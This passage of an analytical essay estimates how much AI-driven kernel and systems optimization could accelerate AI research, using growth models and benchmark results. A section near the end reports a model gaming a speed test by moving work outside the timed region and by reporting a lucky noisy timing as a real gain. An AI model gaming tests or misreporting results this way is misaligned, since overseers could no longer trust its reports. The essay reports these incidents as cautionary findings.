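Systems gains are around 20× in this comparison and only about 4× in the previous one, probably because the old program runs on a different chip. OpenAI ran its 2019 program on hardware from that time. On a fixed modern chip, the same recipe with 32-bit numbers leaves most of the matrix hardware unused, so switching to 16-bit numbers gives a large speedup that the cost comparison had already credited to hardware. In *Modernizing GPT-2*, vishsangale ran a similar test on a single 16 GB graphics card. The 2019 recipe processed about 31,000 tokens per second and the modern version 96,000, a gain of 3.1×. Most of the gain came in the two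 steps that changed the number format, although each also included other software improvements. The step that added FlashAttention-2 and doubled the batch contributed only 1.08×. A test on one hobbyist's card can't confirm a 20× gain on an H100, but it does show where such a gain would come from.

Both answers are valid. Running an old program on a new chip shows the gain from adapting software to that chip, while running it on its original chip shows how much better engineers have become at using whatever chip they have. A forecaster who multiplies the larger factor by the growth in peak speed since 2019 counts the gain from the 16-bit units twice.

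### Counting the same gain twice

Byrnes gives an example of double counting that doesn't involve a new type of chip. A developer trains at 60% utilization, then buys more chips. Moving data is harder in the larger cluster, so utilization drops to 40% until engineers bring it back to 60%. Their work makes training on that cluster 1.5 times as fast, which could be counted as software progress even though it only restores the original utilization.

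Let the cluster grow from 1,000 to 2,000 chips. It did the useful work of 600 chips at peak speed before the expansion, 800 right after it and 1,200 once the engineers had finished. Useful compute has doubled, and any correct account has to arrive at 2×:

| What counts as compute | Growth in compute | Growth credited to systems work | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips × peak speed | 2× | 1× | 2× |
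| Output of the new cluster with the old software | 1.33× | 1.5× | 2× |
| FLOP actually performed | 2× | 1× | 2× |
| Chips × peak speed, plus the repair (wrong) | 2× | 1.5× | 3× |

The 1.5× counts as a software gain if compute growth is measured as what the new cluster would have delivered without the repair. An analyst who measures growth by counting chips has already assumed that each new chip is as useful as the old ones, which is true only because of the repair. Multiplying that count by 1.5 would overstate the result by 50%.

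Counting chips and counting FLOP give the same answer here only because utilization ended where it began. Suppose the developer buys no chips the next year but raises utilization from 60% to 75%. Chips × peak speed stays the same, so the 1.25× gain counts as software. Measured in FLOP performed, compute grows by 1.25×, which already includes the systems gain. Growth in FLOP therefore goes with A alone, and growth in chips × peak speed goes with S. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of both kinds, 4 to 5× a year for the training compute of individual models and about 3.3× a year for the stock of chips, and the right software factor depends on which one a forecaster uses. The two growth rates also differ for other reasons, such as longer runs.

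Byrnes would rather count the repair as compute. That keeps the arithmetic correct but hides the engineers' contribution, since without them the developer would have got only 1.33× from doubling its chips. Leaving the repair out of research output in a Jones equation makes research effort look less productive than it was.

### Amodei's compute multipliers

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, calls any improvement that makes a given result cheaper a "compute multiplier". In a 2025 passage that Byrnes quotes, Amodei gives the example of a multiplier of 2, which lets a developer reach 40% on a coding task for $5 million instead of $10 million, or 60% for $50 million instead of $100 million. The factor is the same at both budgets, so scale-invariance is an assumption built into the definition. The term covers both changes to the model and better use of the hardware. Amodei says every frontier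 company regularly finds multipliers of about 1.2, sometimes one of about 2 and very occasionally one of about 10.

He then recalls that in 2020 his team estimated algorithmic progress at 1.68× a year. He adds that progress has probably sped up, that the old number excludes "efficiency and hardware", and that the number today is maybe 4× a year. This last statement can be read in two ways.

Amodei's 4× a year can be read two ways. On the first reading, it is software alone, and a forecaster would multiply it by the improvement in chips. On the second, it is the whole yearly fall in cost, hardware included. Byrnes cites a 30% yearly improvement in FLOP per dollar, which on the second reading would leave about 3.1× for software. His 2.5× for optimizations, spread over seven years, accounts for 1.14× a year of that. The remaining 2.7× is close to the 2.8× of Ho and colleagues, but the agreement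 is suggestive at best, because it combines two guesses with a historical average that ends in 2023. A forecaster who takes the first reading when Amodei meant the second counts hardware twice, and after five years the forecast is 3.7 times too high.

How long the 4× annual rate lasts also matters, because over seven years it compounds to more than 16,000×. Byrnes thinks Amodei must believe in at least 3,000× over that period, which Byrnes finds implausible, while some of his commenters read the 4× as a rate for 2025 only. The 600× figure from nanochat includes hardware gains, but it doesn't settle the disagreement because it concerns a small model from 2019 and some learning gains grow with scale.

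Byrnes suspects that double counting explains part of the gap. If Anthropic recorded a multiplier of 1.5 each time its engineers restored utilization on a larger cluster, and did so once a year, the recorded gains would multiply to 17-fold after seven years, even though utilization was back where it started. Each multiplier would be correct for the cluster in use at the time. Amodei doesn't say how Anthropic keeps its list, so we don't know whether his 4× includes such entries.

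## Systems work by AI on a fixed stock of chips

If a developer stops buying chips while AI systems take over a growing share of its research, its engineers no longer have to retune their software for new hardware and larger clusters. Utilization can then climb toward its ceiling, and a forecaster can't mistake that climb for hardware growth. All further progress has to come from software, and systems gains can contribute to it in more than one way.

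### Three uses for the same chips

Cunningham and colleagues separate compute into three inputs. Training compute is used to produce the released model, experiment compute to test research ideas, and inference compute to run the AI systems that help with the research. They cite an estimate that OpenAI spent about 10% of its 2024 research and development compute on final training runs and 90% on experiments. They found no spending data for inference, but they quote OpenAI's July 2026 report that the share of research compute going to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months.

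A faster kernel can raise all three. It speeds up an experiment on eight chips for the same reason it speeds up a run on 8,000. Small experiments may gain more, because at the same passage length a faster attention kernel speeds up a narrow model more than a wide one (1.16× versus 1.05× in the earlier estimate). AI systems doing research also benefit when the same kernel processes their prompts, but generating their answers is limited by memory bandwidth and needs different software.

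Better parallelism mostly helps the final training run, because experiments on small clusters lose little time to chips waiting for each other. Keeping a run going when a chip fails also helps a lot on 100,000 chips, but almost not at all in an experiment that ends after an hour.

A developer might use 10% of its chips for the final run and 90% for experiments that each run on at most 128 chips. Parallelism that makes only the final run 1.5 times as fast adds 5% to total useful compute. If the developer keeps the final run at its planned size, that run needs a third fewer chip-hours, and moving the freed chips to experiments gives the experiments 3.7% more compute. A kernel that makes everything 1.16 times as fast gives the experiments 16% more compute.

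Experiments may also have more room for improvement, though this is a guess because published utilization figures mostly describe large training runs. A researcher testing a new kind of layer often has no tuned kernel for it, and a week of an engineer's time to write one can cost more than the chip-hours it would save. An AI agent that wrote a decent kernel in an hour could make it worthwhile.

### What a doubling does to research effort

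Now suppose that systems work doubles the useful compute per chip. How much more research does the developer get?

Cunningham and colleagues show that if a developer minimizes its costs, an input's share of spending equals the percentage by which research effort rises when that input rises by 1%. They cite an estimate that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training models. That leaves about two-thirds for compute. The answer also depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. At σ = 1,

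effort = compute^(2/3) × labor^(1/3)

and doubling compute multiplies effort by 2^(2/3), or about 1.6.

The increase is permanent, but the developer can get it only once. If λ and β are both 1 in the Jones equation, a team that would have needed 12 months for its next doubling of learning efficiency now needs 7.6, and the doubling after that takes 15 months instead of 24. Even raising utilization from 40% to 100% would multiply useful compute by 2.5 and effort by 1.8.

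For other values of σ, with both inputs measured relative to today's,

effort = (⅔ × compute^ρ + ⅓ × labor^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The table shows how much a doubling of useful compute then raises effort:

| Starting point | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today's inputs | 1.50 | 1.59 | 1.63 |
| Ten times the labor | 1.91 | 1.59 | 1.35 |
| Ten times the compute | 1.09 | 1.59 | 1.84 |

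At σ = 0.5 the two inputs are complements, so the scarce one limits research. The gain approaches 2× with ten times the labor, when compute is the bottleneck, and 1× with ten times the compute, when labor is the bottleneck. The pattern reverses at σ = 2, because researchers can then substitute the plentiful input for the scarce one.

Automated research resembles the row with ten times the labor. If σ is 0.5, even unlimited labor could raise research effort to at most 1.5 times today's level, because the experiments would still need chips. Doubling useful compute would raise that limit to 3 times. A systems gain would therefore help an automated laboratory more than a human one, provided that labor and compute are complements.

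### Can labor replace experiments?

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, estimated σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages over that period. If firms responded by using much more compute per employee, then compute and labor must be easy to substitute for each other. A regression on 27 firm-years gave σ = 2.58 (standard error 0.34), which makes them strong substitutes.

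They then replaced research compute with the number of near-frontier experiments a firm could run. This number is research compute divided by the compute of the firm's frontier training, with a constant factor for what researchers can learn from smaller runs. Frontier training grew so fast that the price of one such experiment rose faster than wages. This version gave σ = −0.10. σ cannot be negative in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ were zero, extra labor would achieve nothing without extra experiments.

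Neither estimate is solid. For lack of better data, Whitfill and Wu assumed that every firm in every year used a third as much compute for research as for training. This assumption holds the number of frontier experiments constant, and they warn that the second estimate could be badly wrong. The assumed ratio is also far from the 90% share for experiments that Cunningham and colleagues cite for OpenAI, though the two figures may define training differently. Cunningham and colleagues, who include Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

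For a systems gain, the choice between the two versions matters as much as σ. Whitfill and Wu point out that better algorithms don't increase the number of near-frontier experiments, because they make research compute and training compute more effective in the same proportion. A faster kernel works the same way. If a developer uses a doubling in speed to double the size of its frontier run, it can run only as many near-frontier experiments as before, and research effort doesn't rise. If it keeps the frontier run at its old size, it can run twice as many experiments.

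Better parallelism could even reduce the number of test runs a developer can do. Suppose it lets the final training run grow 1.5-fold, and researchers scale up their test runs by the same factor to keep them informative. If those tests run on small clusters that the better parallelism didn't speed up, the developer can do a third fewer of them.

### AI researchers on the same chips

The 1.6× calculation held labor fixed. When AI systems do part of the research, faster inference also increases research labor. If they did all of it, doubling useful compute for both experiments and inference would double both inputs, so research effort would double regardless of σ.

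*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models the stages before full automation. Capability is the share of research tasks that AI can do, and people have to do the rest. Efficiency is the research output from one unit of inference compute on the tasks AI can do, so a faster serving program raises it. The tasks are complements, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.61. The model leaves out shortages of training and experiment compute.

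In this model, the value of a systems gain depends heavily on the share of tasks AI systems can do. When they supply ten times as much labor as the human staff and can do half of the tasks, doubling their efficiency raises total research output by only 11%, because the half left to humans limits output. With the same labor ratio, if they can do 90% of the tasks, the doubling raises output by 83%.

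Tadepalli finds that progress accelerates by itself only if the returns to efficiency and the returns to capability both exceed 1. The central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency (95% interval 0.45 to 2.52) and 3.45 for capability (0.60 to 8.22). In simulations that draw the inputs at random, progress accelerates in 49% of cases, and efficiency is the weaker condition in 80%.

Better kernels on a fixed stock of chips can't change whether the condition holds, even with an efficiency estimate so close to the threshold. The condition concerns the long run, and the model assumes that efficiency keeps rising by a fixed percentage for every 1% improvement in technology. But systems gains on a fixed stock raise the starting level of efficiency, perhaps substantially, and then stop contributing to its growth.

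### What AlphaEvolve gained

AI systems already do some of this work. Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) describes an agent in which language models propose changes to a program and automatic evaluators run and score the changed versions. The agent stores the programs in a database and uses the promising ones in its next prompts.

AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide large matrix products into smaller pieces than the rules experts had designed. This made an important kernel in Google's Gemini models 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%. Running 1.23 times as fast reduces the kernel's own time by 19%. For that to save 1% of the whole run, the kernel must have taken about 5% of training time. By Amdahl's law, even an infinitely fast version would have saved only that 5%.

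If all of a developer's compute became 1% more productive, research effort would rise by about 0.7% at σ = 1. Seventy such improvements would double useful compute, and 92 would raise utilization from 40% to the 100% limit.

The gain also feeds back into AI research, because AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini. By Cunningham and colleagues' rough figures, 1% more useful training compute adds about 0.06 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, and each point adds about 9% to research effort. The next generation of AI researchers would then contribute about 0.6% more, so a single kernel barely strengthens the feedback loop.

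Google DeepMind also reports that a scheduling rule discovered by AlphaEvolve recovers, on average, 0.7% of Google's computing resources worldwide. The rule can help small jobs as well as large ones. AlphaEvolve also sped up a FlashAttention kernel by 32.5% in the best case. The labor saved may matter more than any of these gains, because kernel optimization that had taken experts weeks now takes days of automated experiments.

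### Kernel benchmarks

Ouyang, Guo and colleagues introduced KernelBench in 2025 to test whether language models can write efficient kernels for GPUs, the graphics chips used in AI. *K-Search* (2026) cites KernelBench as one of the foundations for a newer kernel-writing method. *CompoundingKernel* (2026) lists several other recent systems, including ones from Nvidia and the PyTorch project.

In *Kernel-Smith* (2026), for example, an agent receives a reference program in PyTorch and earlier attempts, some chosen for speed and others for variety. It writes a new kernel, and an evaluator compiles it, checks its results and times it. The agent also receives error logs and hardware details, which it can use to work out why an attempt failed.

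*Dream-RSI* (2026) compares search methods. Its agent, which uses Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro, changes how it explores from round to round. The agent found faster kernels than PACEvolve, a rival method that the researchers limited to two days.

A comparison like this can rank search methods, but a developer can't use it to work out how much training time the resulting kernels would save. A kernel ten times as fast as a plain reference program may still be slower than the one Nvidia ships with its chips. To estimate the saving, the developer has to compare the new kernel with the best one already in production and know what share of the run that production kernel takes.

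### From 3× to 52×

Anthropic tests each model it releases by giving it code that trains a small AI model and asking it to make the code run as fast as possible while still passing the same correctness checks. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that Claude Opus 4 averaged a speedup of about 3× in May 2025 and that Claude Mythos Preview reached about 52× in April 2026. A skilled human would need four to eight hours to reach 4×.

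In its system card for Mythos Preview, Anthropic also gives scores for a separate task in which the model optimizes a kernel:

| | Training code (average) | Kernel (best result) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | about 3× | |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 16.5× | 252× |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34× | 190× |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 51.9× | 399× |
| Skilled human | 4× in 4–8 hours | 4× in 1 hour, 200× in 8, 300× in 40 |

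No developer could train its next model 52 times as fast this way. Anthropic warns that the size of the speedup depends heavily on how much room the starting code leaves for improvement, and that it isn't a real-world training speedup. Neither document names the processor or describes the starting code beyond its purpose, but we can estimate the most efficient that code could have been. If the new code does the same arithmetic in the same number format, the old code used at most 1/52, or 1.9%, of the processor's peak. For the kernel, the limit is 0.25%. Under the same assumption, a training run that already reaches 40% of peak could become at most 2.5 times as fast.

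Gains are much smaller on code that people have already tuned. Recursive's automated system improved the NanoGPT speedrun record by only 3%, after human contestants had worked on it for two years.

The thresholds for the kernel task show the same diminishing returns within a week of work. A human expert reaches 200× in the first eight hours, and the next 32 hours add only a factor of 1.5. So these tests are useful for comparing workers given the same starting code. By that measure, AI systems took less than a year to go from slightly below what a skilled human achieves in half a day to far above it. The setup around the model also affects the scores, and Opus 4.6 reached 427× on the kernel task with an experimental setup.

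### Speedups that came from the test

Mythos Preview also produced speedups that were not real. In the training-code task, it identified a function that the test called before starting the clock and moved all the relevant computation there, so the timed part only had to look up the answer. The final code did nearly the same work as before, but most of it was not timed. Anthropic's checks caught this, the company excluded such trials from the scores, and people reviewed every top result.

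In a subtler case from everyday use, an Anthropic employee asked Mythos Preview to optimize a piece of code. After finishing, the model ran about 160 more experiments, most of them reruns of identical code to get a lucky measurement. The stable median was about 7.58 microseconds, but the model recorded a run of 7.473 microseconds as its new best, a 1.4% improvement with no change to the code.

A 1.4% difference is negligible beside a 52-fold speedup, but it matters near the hardware's limit, where gains are small. The newest attention kernel beat FlashAttention-4 by an average of 7.3%, and AlphaEvolve cut Gemini's training time by 1%. An agent that keeps the best of many noisy timings can accumulate apparent improvements that produce no real speedup. A developer can prevent this by repeating runs and using a timer the agent can't alter, but these precautions slow down automated testing, which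 is attractive because it is fast.

### A fast start and a low ceiling

Even with those precautions, a kernel is quick to test. An evaluator can time it in minutes, while Agrusa and colleagues had to train on well over 150 billion tokens before the ranking of their four-bit recipes settled. If AI helps most where results are easy to verify, as Cunningham and colleagues expect, AI research would accelerate first in systems work.

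Systems gains also pay off sooner. Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, models the delay between an improvement and its return as higher research productivity. Each improvement has a reproduction number, which compares how much it raises that productivity with how much harder it makes the next step. Above 1, small gains amplify themselves. However much research a developer does, though, a gain can't double faster than once every

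ln 2 × delay / ln(reproduction number)

With a reproduction number of 1.5 and a six-month wait for the next model, the limit is about 10 months. A better inference kernel can be deployed within days and immediately lets the same chips run more AI researchers. With a two-week delay, the limit falls below one month.

In the same model, such a phase can end because progress gets harder near a frontier. Burtsev assumes that it gets harder at a rate of 2 divided by the remaining distance. If the frontier is 80% utilization, the distance from 40% is ln(80/40), or 0.69, and the rate is 2.9. At 70% utilization the rate is 15, so the feedback from AI to research would have to become about five times as strong to keep the reproduction number where it was. Cunningham and colleagues reach a similar result with their growth spurts. A new chip would move the frontier, but here the stock of chips is fixed.

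In Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement*, Nathan Lambert accepts that AI is automating engineering and helping developers run their chips at higher utilization. He describes the results as "fixed improvements in the rate and scale of experimentation" and expects progress to look more linear than exponential in hindsight. He also doubts that thousands of agents can work productively on one problem, because similar models tend to propose similar solutions. Cunningham and Whitfill are less confident of a slowdown in their METR note. They list many bottlenecks that could make an acceleration fizzle out, but they don't find the evidence for any of them overwhelming and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

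The case for a brief acceleration from systems work alone is much stronger. If learning efficiency grows 2.8-fold a year and AI agents double utilization from 40% to 80% in one year, software efficiency grows 5.6-fold that year and about 2.8-fold the next.

Learning efficiency might also grow faster by then, because researchers would have up to twice as much compute for experiments. A longer acceleration would therefore have to come from learning research rather than kernels. Lambert sees AI systems starting to move from writing kernels to choosing architectures, but doubts that this shift will produce the new paradigms a takeoff would need.

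### The twofold threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI that dramatically accelerates research, which the company describes as compressing roughly two years of progress into one. In April 2026 it judged that Mythos Preview had not reached this threshold, although the model had passed almost all the human-based thresholds in the company's research tasks. Anthropic could no longer use those tasks to measure how close a model was to that level of acceleration. In September 2026 it still found no sustained 2× acceleration.

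The April judgment rested mainly on daily use. Of 18 employees surveyed, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Anthropic also gives examples of failures, including one in systems work. An employee asked Mythos Preview for a tutorial on transferring GPU optimizations to a different accelerator. The model based the tutorial on a technique that production models don't use, invented a function that doesn't exist and drew a pipeline schedule with its stages in the wrong order. It corrected these errors only after the employee pressed it to check.

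A 52× gain on one task is compatible with a gain of less than 2× overall. Anthropic notes that doubling each person's productivity would fall far short of doubling the rate of progress. In the formula with a one-third share for labor and σ = 1, doubling labor productivity raises research effort by a factor of 1.26. In a company survey, the median researcher reported producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as without AI, which Anthropic considers somewhat too high. Even if that estimate were accurate, research effort would rise by a factor of only 1.6. To double research effort through labor alone, AI would have to make the whole research staff eight times as productive.

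Doubling useful compute would multiply research effort by another 1.6. Together with the fourfold gain in labor productivity, it would raise research effort 2.5-fold, which could push progress past the threshold for a time. But ideas would keep getting harder to find, and the developer could not double utilization again.
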